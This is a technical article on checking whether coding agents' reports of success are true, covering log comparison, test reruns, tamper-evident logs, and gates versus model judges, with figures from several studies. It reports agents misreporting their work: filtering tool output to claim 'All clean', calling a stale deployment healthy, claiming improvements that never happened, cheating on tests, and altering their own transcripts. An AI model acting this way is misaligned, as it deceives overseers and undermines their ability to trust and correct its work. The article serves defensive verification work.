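| --- | --- | --- |
| Command | The project's full test command | A build or a formatting check |
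| Exit code | 0 from the test runner | 0 from a program that shortened the output |
| Test counts | 42 passed | 41 passed, 1 skipped |
| Filter | None | Only tests with "cart" in their name |
| Commit | The delivered one | An earlier one |
| Last edit | Before the run began | During or after the run |

The claim is supported only if all six facts match. A failed test in the log of the last run contradicts the claim. If a fact is missing or doesn't match, the claim is unsupported but may still be true.

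Two cases from Yang and colleagues show why these details matter. In one, the agent filtered the output of Biome, a tool that checks code for errors and formatting, and kept only a line saying that it had checked 236 files and applied no fixes. The agent announced "All clean", but a later run found a formatting error and showed that the same line can appear alongside errors. In the other, an agent pushed a fix and reported production "deployed and healthy". The health check had passed, but its result listed an older commit because the new version hadn't started yet.

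The time of the last edit is the hardest fact to get right. An agent can change files with its editing tool, but also with a shell command, a code formatter or a process it left running. A list of calls to the editing tool misses changes made in the other ways. It is safer to fingerprint all the files before and after the test run and compare both fingerprints with that of the delivered version.

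The program also has to determine what the claim refers to, since "Everything is green now" could mean the whole suite or one file. Yang and colleagues suggest that a claim should specify the version, the conditions of the check, the supporting record and what remains unverified. If the harness requires the agent to fill in these fields, the program can compare them directly.

A log comparison takes seconds and works even on sessions that ended months ago. However, logs often don't contain enough evidence to settle a claim. About a quarter of the claims checked in issue 104504 remained undecided, and Yang and colleagues set aside 56 of 395 claims for lack of evidence.

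Someone may also have altered the log, as agents did with their own transcripts in the Hugging Face break-in. *Bounded Loops* describes a harness that pairs each agent with a gate the agent can't write to. The harness keeps its log outside the agent's workspace, and each row contains a hash (a short fingerprint) of the row before it. If someone edits a row in the middle, its hash no longer matches the one stored in the next row.

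This protection has two gaps. The last row, which holds the final verdict, has no later row to check it against, and anyone who can rewrite the whole file can recompute every hash. The latest hash therefore has to be copied somewhere the agent can't change it, such as a build log that only accepts new entries. Even then, an intact chain shows only that nobody changed the rows after they were written, and a row may have been wrong from the start.

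### Rerunning the check

A rerun doesn't use the agent's claim at all. It is the execution gate described at the beginning, applied to the delivered commit.

*Don't ask your coding agent if it worked* (Zafar, 2026) describes a study by Xinya Du that graded 855 Claude Code sessions by running the code the agent produced. In some sessions, the agent had to write faster code for graphics cards. It scored only if the code compiled, matched a reference on newly generated inputs and ran faster than the reference. In others, it had to repair a script that trains a small language model. The grader reran the repaired script for 2,500 steps and checked whether the model's error fell within the correct script's range. Zafar points out that nothing the agent said about its work affected the score.

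The gate must test the current contents of the pull request rather than a commit the agent names. In the "Done" case, tests on the named commit would presumably have passed even though the pull request lacked the changes. In the "deployed and healthy" case, even a rerun on the right commit would have missed the problem, because the fix wasn't running in production. To verify that claim, the gate must check which version the server is running.

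A rerun also can't verify what an agent did earlier. If the agent says it opened the checkout page and the layout looked right, a new test run doesn't show whether it did. A rerun is a poor measure of honesty too, because it may confirm a claim based on a stale run or contradict an honest claim when a test is flaky. A team needs the rerun to decide whether to merge a change, and the log to judge how reliable its agent's reports are.

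| | Log comparison by a program | Log comparison by a model | Rerun |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cost | Seconds | A model has to read the session | A clean environment and the full running time of the tests |
| Can settle | Whether a recorded run supports the claim | Also claims about completeness or causes | Whether the delivered commit passes now |
| Can miss | Errors in the log | Errors in the log, and subtle mismatches | Claims about past actions, delivery or deployment |

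Rerunning a twelve-minute test suite for fifty reports takes ten hours of machine time. Yang and colleagues don't report what their detector costs to run, but they found that when users had to find the errors themselves, each case took an average of 4.3 further user turns and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent time (median 5.6 minutes). These figures cover only errors that users noticed and pursued, so the average unchecked error may take less time to deal with, or may do far more harm if it reaches customers.

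The two methods work well together. During the work, a quick log comparison can show the agent that it has edited the code since its last test run. Before the merge, the gate reruns the tests, unless it has already run the same command on the same commit in its own sandbox.

Harnesses don't seem to check by default whether a tool call backs up an agent's claim. Joshi (2026), in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, tried ten harnesses by hand and found none that did this during a session. Joshi didn't record the versions, so some of these harnesses may have added such a check since.

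### An agent may lower a verdict but never raise it

Jarmak separates a piece of work from the attempts to complete it. An agent's own report can move an attempt only as far as "outcome ready", meaning ready for verification. Completing the work requires evidence observed by someone or something other than the agent. Her book mentions a model that submitted work in 100% of its trials but solved only 44% of them according to an outside check, so a submission alone is weak evidence of success.

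An agent's doubts are more useful than its confidence. It may know that it removed a failing test or that a page still shows sample data. A gate can use this information without trusting the agent's successes. Rank the verdicts from fail through no result to pass, and treat "unsure" as no result. The final verdict is then the lower of the gate's result and the agent's claim:

| Gate's result | Agent claims a pass | Agent claims a fail | Agent is unsure |
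| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pass | **Pass**: admit the change | **Fail**: the agent names the fault and repairs it | **No result**: check the point in doubt |
| Fail | **Fail**: return the evidence and record a false claim | **Fail**: return the evidence | **Fail**: return the evidence |
| No result | **No result**: block and repeat the check | **Fail**: the agent continues working | **No result**: block and repeat the check |

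Only one of the nine combinations admits the change. When the agent claims a pass, the final verdict is always the gate's result, so the claim has no effect. The record should keep the gate's result and the agent's claim alongside the final verdict, so that readers can later tell whether a failure came from a test or from the agent's claim.

*Bounded Loops* proves a similar result for a model that acts as an additional judge. If a change must satisfy both the gate and the judge, the judge can add false rejects but not false accepts, because every accepted change has also passed the gate. Manipulating the judge with hidden instructions can't get a change that fails the gate accepted either, because the gate's result stays the same.

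The earlier suite, which passes 98% of correct patches and 25% of wrong ones, illustrates the effect. Suppose the agent claims success for 95% of its correct patches and 90% of its wrong ones, whether or not the tests pass.

| Rule | Correct patches admitted | Wrong patches admitted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The gate alone decides | 98% | 25% |
| Both the gate and the agent must say pass | 93.1% | 22.5% |
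| Either one is enough | 99.9% | 92.5% |

The agent's doubts catch few errors here, and they hold up some correct patches. Letting its confidence count would almost disable the gate.

*Bounded Loops* goes further. Its harness stores the agent's claim but never uses it to make a decision. This is simpler and makes sense for an agent that doubts everything, but the gate also ignores the agent's warnings about problems that no test would catch.

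Under this rule, an agent that admits a problem gets its change blocked, while one that doesn't may get it merged. An agent trained on merged changes may therefore learn to stop admitting problems. Training should reward accurate admissions, even when the gate blocks the change.

### When the agent claims a pass and the gate has no result

Suppose the agent working on the web shop reports that all 42 tests pass. The gate starts a sandbox, but the database image fails to download and the test runner never starts. The gate therefore returns "no result" and blocks the change.

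Zafar also argues that a check that didn't run or finish should be treated as a separate result. In most setups Zafar has seen, it counts as a success. For example, when the test step times out, no test has failed, so the result appears green.

An agent's claim that its tests passed is not a safe substitute for a missing gate result, even if its log shows a full test run on the same commit with exit code 0. If the claim were enough, the easiest time to get a change accepted would be when the gate was broken. Code that hangs or runs out of memory is also more likely than working code to leave the gate without a result.

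The gate should first determine whether the change caused the problem. *Bounded Loops* bases this decision on who owns the missing or unreadable file. Before the run, the gate's author lists the files that the agent may not touch, such as the gate's own code and reference data. If one of those files is unreadable, the gate can't judge the work, and another attempt by the agent won't help. If the agent's own file is empty or malformed, the work is at fault, and the gate should fail it and send it back. Both cases may produce the same error message, so the gate can't tell them apart by the message alone.

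Before the researchers adopted this rule, 24 of their checkers responded to a broken file from an agent by reporting that they couldn't check it. This stopped the whole run, so the agent wasn't told to repair the file. It also made the error rate look perfect, because 84 of the 233 deliberately broken examples were counted as "not judged" and left out.

In the web shop, the agent doesn't own the database image, so a failed download is an infrastructure error and the gate retries. If the image still doesn't download, a person takes over. The agent's log can help that person find the cause, for example if the agent used a stored copy of the same image. If the person merges anyway, the record should show a human exception, not a pass.

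Loom, an open-source tool that Zafar builds for coding agents, orders its answers similarly when it reviews a change. It reports known gaps first. If it finds none but some checks didn't run in full, it reports "unsettled" and lists those checks. It reports "no gaps" only when every check has finished.

Another part of Loom checks statements such as "nothing calls this function". Finding a caller refutes the statement, but finding none leaves it "not established", because the tool's index can miss indirect calls. This result is meant to prevent an agent from deleting a function after a single search finds no caller.

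### Checkers make mistakes too

*Bounded Loops* reports that 47 gates in its own catalogue passed when the thing they were supposed to check was missing. All 47 had been reviewed and were already in use. An agent could have satisfied such a gate by deleting the file it was supposed to check. One gate was meant to catch invented legal citations, but it built its search pattern from a list of real ones, so it never examined an invented citation that named a series of law reports not on the list.

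A later audit, by AI agents that had not written the code, found three checks that took their answer from the thing they were checking:

- A rule about the reason given for a verdict relied on the verdict itself.
- A test of a platform's installation policy asked a stand-in for the platform.
- The record of which gate had run copied the name that the gate supplied, so a gate could have labelled its result as another gate's.

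A log comparison can show which check ran only if the program that starts the check writes the log entry. More generally, values used to verify a report need to come from a source that the part being checked can't control.

The researchers had proved that the chain of hashes described above would reveal edits, but for four releases the code that wrote the log didn't create the chain. For every declared limit, they now ask which test would fail if somebody deleted the code that enforces it, which is a good question to ask about any gate.

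Joshi found a different problem in Crewroom, a private harness that Joshi built and assessed. In one run, Crewroom reported that a command had "timed out after 3s", but the command kept running, finished and held up the session for 45 seconds. In all three attempts by a user to stop a 30-second command after four seconds, Crewroom reported the command as "aborted before completion", but it ran to the end.

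These are only a few runs of one harness, but the fault directly affects log comparison. If an agent repeats the logged message "the command was aborted" while the command is still running, a comparison with the log would confirm the false claim. The running command can also change files after the last edit in the log, or alter a database while the next test is using it. A gate should therefore stop every process that a command has started and confirm that each has ended before recording the result.

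Joshi uses mutation testing to see whether a recording of the harness's behaviour is sensitive enough. A team can test its claim checker similarly, using reports known to be false: one based on a stale run, one on a filtered run and one on an older commit. It should also include true reports, since a checker that flags everything would catch all the false ones. Yang and colleagues propose adding an overcautious report of the same work, so that agents don't get credit for withdrawing claims that the record supports.

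### When a true report isn't enough

In the plugin case, the agent ran one startup test with a fake client, and the test passed in 19 milliseconds. The agent then told the user that the plugin should start normally, but it hung when the user tried it immediately afterward.

Yang and colleagues suggest that a faithful report would have said that the plugin starts with a fake client and that nobody has yet tested it in the real application. That report would pass every method of checking in this section, because the log contains the test, a rerun would probably succeed again, and the agent claims nothing more. The plugin would still hang, because the test never contacted the services the plugin depends on.

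The faithful report is more useful because the user learns which check is still missing. But it doesn't make the test stronger, and a gate that relied on that test alone would have admitted the plugin with either report.

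## Do outside gates decide better than the agent or a model judge?

An outside gate decides better than the agent when it can check the result that matters. A separate model judge also decides better than the agent, but it comes close to an outside check only when the text it reads contains the evidence it needs.

### Three gates for a sign-up page

In *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, Park and Choi (2026) asked an agent to edit a small web application so that more visitors would sign up. The agent could change the landing page, the steps of the sign-up process and the marketing text. The visitors were simulated. A program checked whether the page had a clear sign-up button and measured the page's size, the number of sign-up steps and the length of the text. A fixed formula calculated the number of sign-ups from these four facts, so the same page always got the same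 number.

The agent didn't know the formula and had no network route to the simulator. In each cycle it proposed one change, and a gate either accepted the change or restored the previous version. Park and Choi compared three gates:

- The first gate trusted the agent's own report.
- The second was a model judge, stronger than the agent, which read the agent's summary, the full files, the changes and its own earlier verdicts.
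- The third accepted a change only if the simulated sign-ups rose.

Each gate had three runs of six cycles, which makes 54 cycles in total. The agent claimed an improvement in all 54, but in 56% of them sign-ups didn't rise. The published rates imply these counts:

| Gate | Accepted when sign-ups didn't rise | Accepted when they rose | Average peak | Average at the end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
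| The agent's report | 10 of 10 | 8 of 8 | 95.0 | 76.7 |
| Model judge | 4 of 10 | 5 of 8 | 100.0 | 86.7 |
| Simulated sign-ups | 0 of 10 | 8 of 8 | 113.0 | 113.0 |

The runs started from an average of 33.3 sign-ups and gained a lot early on because the original page had obvious faults. Later changes sounded sensible but often did harm. In one run with the self-trusting gate, three good changes raised sign-ups from 33 to 104. The agent then added customer praise, an email field and a testimonial, and reported all three as improvements, although sign-ups fell to 91.

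The judge had instructions to require evidence and reject by default, and a warning that decorative additions can make a page too heavy. The judge still accepted a styled banner with a list of benefits, which reduced sign-ups by 23. It also rejected two rewrites that would have added 15 and 16 sign-ups, because it concluded that they had broken some links.

Park and Choi's experiment is too small to show whether the judge could tell good changes from bad ones. They call its decisions "effectively independent" of the real result, although it accepted improvements more often (63%) than other changes (40%). A judge that picked nine of the 18 changes at random would do at least this well about a third of the time.

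### Why the outside gate made no errors

Park and Choi point out that the third gate made no errors by definition. It accepts a change only if simulated sign-ups rise, and an error means accepting a change when they don't. The gate would have made no errors whatever the simulator measured. For the same reason, its pages could never score worse from one cycle to the next. The other two gates' mistakes are informative because those results could have turned out differently.

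The size of those mistakes depends on the formula. Park and Choi chose one in which a heavier page loses sign-ups, so decorative additions tend to do harm. They support this choice with research on real websites, where by some reports about two thirds of the ideas that experts find plausible don't help. That research makes the direction of the result believable.

Real sign-ups are also noisy. Suppose 1,000 people visit each version of a page, and 5% sign up on the current version. A change that truly raises the rate to 5.5% would fail to show a gain about three times in ten, and one that lowers it to 4.5% would look like a gain almost as often. A gate on a live website would reject some good changes and accept some bad ones, and it couldn't decide until enough people had visited.

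A measurement can also miss what people want. When the agent removed the step that verifies email addresses, sign-ups rose by 7. The judge rejected this change because it would only add unverified accounts. The table lists this rejection as a mistake, but many website owners would agree with the judge.

Another comparison suggests that the benefit comes from the decision itself. The third gate normally also gave the agent the number of sign-ups it had gained or lost. When the gate returned only "accepted" or "rejected", the final average was 110.0, close to the original 113.0. With three runs each, the comparison could have missed a moderate benefit from the numbers.

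The paper is a preliminary draft by two independent researchers, Park and Choi, and it covers one agent model. They changed their definition of an error after writing down their hypotheses. The original definition counted only accepted changes that had no effect. By that definition none of the gates made any errors, because every bad change that the first two gates accepted had done harm. The new definition is more sensible, and they report the results under both.

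### When the judge can see everything

If the judge failed because it lacked information, it should succeed when it has all of it. Park and Choi tested this with a second task, in which they gave the judge both the page and the five written requirements the page had to meet: a form, an email field, a submit button, exactly three steps and 40 to 80 words of text.

This time the judge made no errors. Once the page met all five requirements, the agent kept polishing the wording, and the judge rejected those changes as no improvement. The self-trusting gate again accepted every change, although half of them achieved nothing. An earlier version of the experiment had cut off part of the judge's input, and 17% of the changes the judge accepted were useless, so a judge needs the complete evidence.

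The second task supports the explanation but isn't a strong case for using a judge, since a short script could check the same five requirements. A judge is more useful when the standard is visible but hard to program, such as whether an error message is easy to understand. It can't tell from reading the code whether a payment reaches the bank, because the bank's reply isn't in the code.

### Agents that always submit

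*Confident and Wrong* (Mehta, 2026) compares how often four models submitted a patch with how often the patch passed SWE-bench's tests. It covers 1,750 recorded runs on 50 tasks. Each model attempted every task five times, which accounts for 1,000 runs, and the other 750 tested extra instructions.

Jarmak's example of the gap between submission and success comes from a study in which GPT-5 submitted a patch in all 250 of its ordinary runs and solved the task in 44% of them. Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted in only 70% of its runs but solved the task in 50%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 submitted in 97% and solved 65%, while Llama 4 Maverick submitted in 99% and solved 18%. Ranking the models by submission rate would put Gemini last, although it had a higher success rate than GPT-5 and Llama.

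On 19 of the 50 tasks, GPT-5 submitted a patch in all five runs and none of them passed. The five patches for such a task were far more alike than patches for unrelated tasks, so it seems to have repeated the same misunderstanding. Asking the agent again and checking whether its answers agree wouldn't expose an error like that.

Extra instructions didn't help much either. GPT-5 solved 44.4% normally, 46.0% when it first had to explain the bug, and 44.0% when it first had to write a failing test. The failing-test result fits *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), where submissions that followed a passing run of the agent's tests failed the hidden requirements 8.3% of the time, against 8.6% for all submissions.

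Mehta also gave the models reports of bugs that were already fixed. The right response was to change nothing, but the models edited the correct code in 60% to 90% of runs.

Mehta counts any non-empty patch as a submission, so the study doesn't measure false claims. An agent with serious doubts may still submit its best attempt, especially if the harness has no good way to express those doubts. The 44% is therefore weak evidence about the agent's judgement.

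The study has one author, uses 50 tasks from five Python projects, and tests models that others have since overtaken. It also treats SWE-bench's tests as ground truth. Eight of the tasks went unsolved by every model in every run, which Mehta attributes to misleading bug reports. That is 16% of the tasks, the same share of the benchmark in which OpenAI's audit found serious flaws. The match may be a coincidence, but faulty tests could explain some of these failures.

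### A second model that can run the code

A judge that can run the code itself isn't limited to what the transcript shows. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied such a judge, which they call a critic, in *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*. The critic starts with a fresh context, receives the task and the agent's changes, and can run its own checks in the agent's sandbox, but it can't edit the work. It sends its findings to the agent, which revises the code.

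The researchers compared critics with several ways of getting the agent to check itself. They tested seven coding models on about 30 tasks each from SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work. Without extra checking, the models solved an average of 70.9% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks and 55.1% of the Terminal-Bench tasks. The table shows how many percentage points each approach added and its cost as a multiple of the normal cost.

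| Who checks the work | Terminal-Bench | SWE-bench | Cost on Terminal-Bench | Cost on SWE-bench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The agent, told to at the start | +1.2 to +3.3 | −1.1 to +3.9 | 1.03–1.08 | 0.93–0.94 |
| The agent, reminded as it works | +3.5 to +5.4 | −0.3 to +3.6 | 0.90–1.12 | 0.85–0.89 |
| The agent, when it tries to finish | +0.7 to +6.0 | −0.5 to +6.2 | 1.60–1.76 if the harness rejects the attempt | 1.48–1.56 if the harness rejects the attempt |
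| A separate critic | +5.9 to +9.5 | +3.9 to +6.6 | 1.13–1.25 | 1.00–1.04 |

In one task, an agent translated a COBOL program into Python, and the translation passed the agent's own checks. The critic then tried a calculation with a negative result. The Python version wrote a minus sign where the COBOL program's unsigned field had none, which broke the record format. The agent reproduced the error, fixed it and passed the benchmark's tests.

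On Terminal-Bench, every way of using a critic beat or nearly matched the best form of self-checking. The SWE-bench result is less convincing, because the best self-checking design gained 6.2 points, almost as much as the best critic, though at a much higher cost. The critics' average gain on SWE-bench also depends heavily on one model, Kimi K2.7 Code, which gained 14 to 21 points from them. Without it, the average falls to between 1.9 and 4.8 points.

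The experiment doesn't show how well a critic would work as a gate, because the critic never accepts or blocks anything. The benchmark's tests decide which tasks count as solved. A critic could raise the score by finding a few real bugs while missing many others, and the paper doesn't report the critic's false-accept and false-reject rates.

It also doesn't separate the benefit of running code from the benefit of a second opinion, because every critic could run code. The nearest evidence comes from 18 visual tasks, such as games and interactive charts, where human raters compared the results without knowing who had checked them. Requiring the critic to look at the rendered page raised the raters' net preference for the version it had checked from 21.2 to 23.8 points when the critic had the agent's changes, and from 13.2 to 21.6 when it also had the transcript. This suggests that looking at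 the running product helps, particularly when the critic has the agent's transcript.

### Programs that a model writes in advance

In another arrangement, a model writes a checking program before anyone attempts the task, and the program then decides without the model. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) presents a harness for writing such programs. The model gets the task and the starting environment, but no reference solution or attempts at the task. The harness also gives it a list of the evidence that the program will receive, a library of rules for fields such as airlines and banking, and nine principles, such as accepting correct work that looks different from what the model expected.

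The researchers compared the programs' verdicts with those of each benchmark's official checks, using attempts whose official verdicts they had first vetted. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

```
kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)
```

If two checks agree on 90% of attempts and chance alone would give 50%, kappa is 0.8. The researchers also counted a missing verdict as wrong, since a program that crashes is no use as a gate.

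When all the harnesses used GLM-5.2, Veritas scored higher than seven ordinary agent harnesses on all four benchmarks that run programs. It reached 0.79 on τ²-bench (simulated customer-service conversations), 0.72 on SWE-bench Verified, 0.55 on a set of scientific tasks and 0.47 on Terminal-Bench. Its lead over the best competitor was only 0.03 to 0.08, while two runs of the same Claude Code setup on τ²-bench differed by 0.083. With GPT-5.6-sol, OpenAI's own harness scored higher than Veritas on all three benchmarks compared. The evidence that Veritas is the best harness is therefore weaker than the evidence for the general finding that models can write useful checks.

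The programs' errors are mostly false rejects. On Terminal-Bench, they accepted only 45% of the reference solutions, but rejected 97% of the empty attempts and 89% of the damaged ones. A gate with these rates would block a lot of bad work, but also more than half of the good work. Most of the attempts were artificial, such as a correct solution with one line removed, so an agent's real mistakes may be harder to catch.

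A good checking program tests a solution on cases with known answers, as one scientific task shows. The agent has to write a function that locates damage on a plate from ultrasonic signals, but the only signals supplied come from an undamaged plate. A harness without Veritas's additions wrote a check that tested only whether the function returned a point on the plate, so it accepted a placeholder that always returned the centre. The check written with Veritas simulated damage at three known points and required the function to find each within 3 cm. The placeholder failed this check, and the reference solution passed.

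Official checks more often make the opposite error, passing patches that should fail. For DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks, researchers removed one block of changes at a time from the reference patches. In 36 of 106 tasks, at least one incomplete patch still got full marks.

### A judge that ignored what it was scoring

Wang and Qi (2026), in *Recoverability and Verifier Strength*, found that a model judge in their platform had stopped judging without anyone noticing. The platform improves customer-service agents automatically, partly by training models on records of earlier conversations. Before training, the judge scored how varied the training data were, and the platform rejected data that scored too low. The judge was prompted to reward data drawn from many different tasks and penalise data dominated by a few. Its input included the most common task's share of the data as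 a number.

The researchers raised that share from 33% to 83% and changed nothing else. The judge returned 0.250 in all 40 runs. It returned the same score when they removed every mention of imbalance from the prompt. No error message appeared. Until then, the platform's developers had assumed the gate worked because it always returned a score. Wang and Qi call this "silent gate collapse".

Nine of the 37 configurations tested gave a constant score regardless of the imbalance. All nine used Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest of three judge models, but so did 33 of the 37 configurations overall, so that count alone doesn't implicate the model. Stronger evidence comes from a direct comparison in which both larger models, given the same inputs, lowered their scores as the imbalance grew. Haiku did respond to the imbalance when the data came from six tasks instead of three, so testing it on one dataset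 wouldn't have guaranteed that it worked on another.

The judge was scoring training data, and the study doesn't show how often judges of code fail this way. The remedies apply more widely. A team can remove the property a judge is supposed to assess from its input and check whether the score changes. Wang and Qi also replaced the vague instruction with a rule that the score may not exceed 0.10 if one task supplies more than half of the data. The judge's score stayed within the limit in all 30 runs, whereas with the original wording it had never been that low on the same inputs. But an ordinary program could apply a rule that precise.

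### Two checks on the same conversations

Wang and Qi also compared a model judge with programs on the same 80 conversations, in which an agent served simulated airline customers. They classified each conversation as successful or failed using the final state of the airline's database and, in the few cases where it applied, a check of the agent's messages. The judge assessed each conversation against written statements about what should have happened. It accepted 4 of the 42 failed conversations and rejected 8 of the 38 successful ones.

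A program that compared the agent's actions with a reference list made more false accepts than the model judge (21% against 10%) but fewer false rejects (12% against 21%). The program is also an outside check, but it examines the agent's actions rather than the result. The judge's four false accepts all came from one task, so its true false-accept rate could be as high as 37%, and the difference in false accepts between the two may be due to chance.

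The database is also an imperfect standard. Zhang, Bai and colleagues audited τ²-bench, the source of these conversations, and found 23 airline tasks in which an agent that does nothing gets full marks, because the correct outcome leaves the database unchanged and nothing else is scored. If Wang and Qi's test set included some of these tasks, the judge may have been right to reject a few of the conversations that were counted as successful.

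The same audit tested the consistency of the model judge that MCP-Atlas, a benchmark of tool use, uses for all 500 of its tasks. The judge changed its verdict on 72 tasks when given the same input twice, at the setting meant to minimise random variation. It was supposed to accept numbers within 5% of the right value, which a program would have done without error, but it rejected numbers that were 4% off on 100 tasks and accepted numbers that were 6% off on 40.

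### How the checks compare

The next table combines these results with some from earlier sections. Entries marked "inferred" follow from how a check works, and the others are measurements.

| Check | False accepts | False rejects | Repeatability | Extra cost | What it can judge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The agent's own claim | 30 of 30 page changes | 0 of 24 | Claimed success every time | Almost none (inferred) | Anything, but its verdict may carry no information |
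| A judge that only reads | 4 of 10 page changes; 4 of 42 conversations | 3 of 8; 8 of 38 | Changed its verdict on 72 of 500 tasks | One or a few model calls (inferred) | Work whose evidence is in the text |
| A model that can run the product | 0 of 20 checks of faulty toy applications | 5 of 20 checks of correct ones | Browser testers varied between runs | Up to 25%, including repairs | Also visual and interactive work |
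| A program written by a model | 3% of empty attempts, 11% of damaged ones | 55% of reference solutions | Like any other test once written (inferred) | About 1.7 million input tokens per τ²-bench task | Work that leaves a record a program can inspect |
| Tests written by people | 17 of 567 planted faults | Rate unknown; about 16% of SWE-bench Verified tasks have serious flaws | Same verdict in 1,210 of 1,210 regrades | Writing time and machine time (inferred) | Behaviour that somebody specified (inferred) |

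The rows come from different kinds of work, so the numbers in a column can't be used to rank the checks. Only three of the comparisons applied different checks to the same tasks. Park and Choi compared the agent's claim, a reading judge and a measured outcome. Wang and Qi compared a reading judge with two kinds of program. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues compared self-checking with a critic, but measured only how many tasks were solved in the end.

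None of these studies gave the same patches to a test suite, a model that runs the code and a judge that only reads. The claim that a model makes fewer false accepts with access to the running code is therefore an inference, though a reasonable one, since that access can reveal things the transcript doesn't contain. A good experiment would mix correct patches with the wrong ones from the SWE-bench audits, which had all passed the original tests.

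The evidence on reading judges also conflicts. Park and Choi cite the EvilGenie benchmark, in which a judge was very good at spotting coding agents that cheated on their tests, and held-out tests added little. They also cite a study of false success reports in which no combination of five judges and five prompts detected the false reports reliably. In ImpossibleBench, judges caught most of the cheating on short problems but only about half on large projects. Judges seem to do well when the fault is plain in the text and worse when they have to know how a large system behaves.

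### Adding a judge to a gate

A team can use both a gate and a model judge. On some tasks, *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of very long programming jobs, runs fixed tests and also has a model operate the finished product. It takes the lower of the two scores, so the model can lower the score from the tests but can't raise it.

Whether this is worthwhile depends on the judge's error rates. The table extends the earlier example of a test suite and 1,000 patches, 600 of them correct, by adding a judge with the error rates from each experiment, assuming the judge's mistakes are independent of the suite's.

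| | Correct patches admitted | Wrong patches admitted | Share of admitted patches that are correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The suite alone | 588 | 100 | 85% |
| With the judge from the airline conversations | 465 | 10 | 98% |
| With the judge from the sign-up page | 368 | 40 | 90% |

The first judge removes 90 wrong patches and delays 123 correct ones, which may be acceptable for a payment system. The second removes 60 and delays 220. These experiments did not test either judge on code patches, so a team would have to measure its own judge on patches it already knows to be right or wrong. These should include wrong patches that pass the tests, because the tests already catch the other wrong ones.
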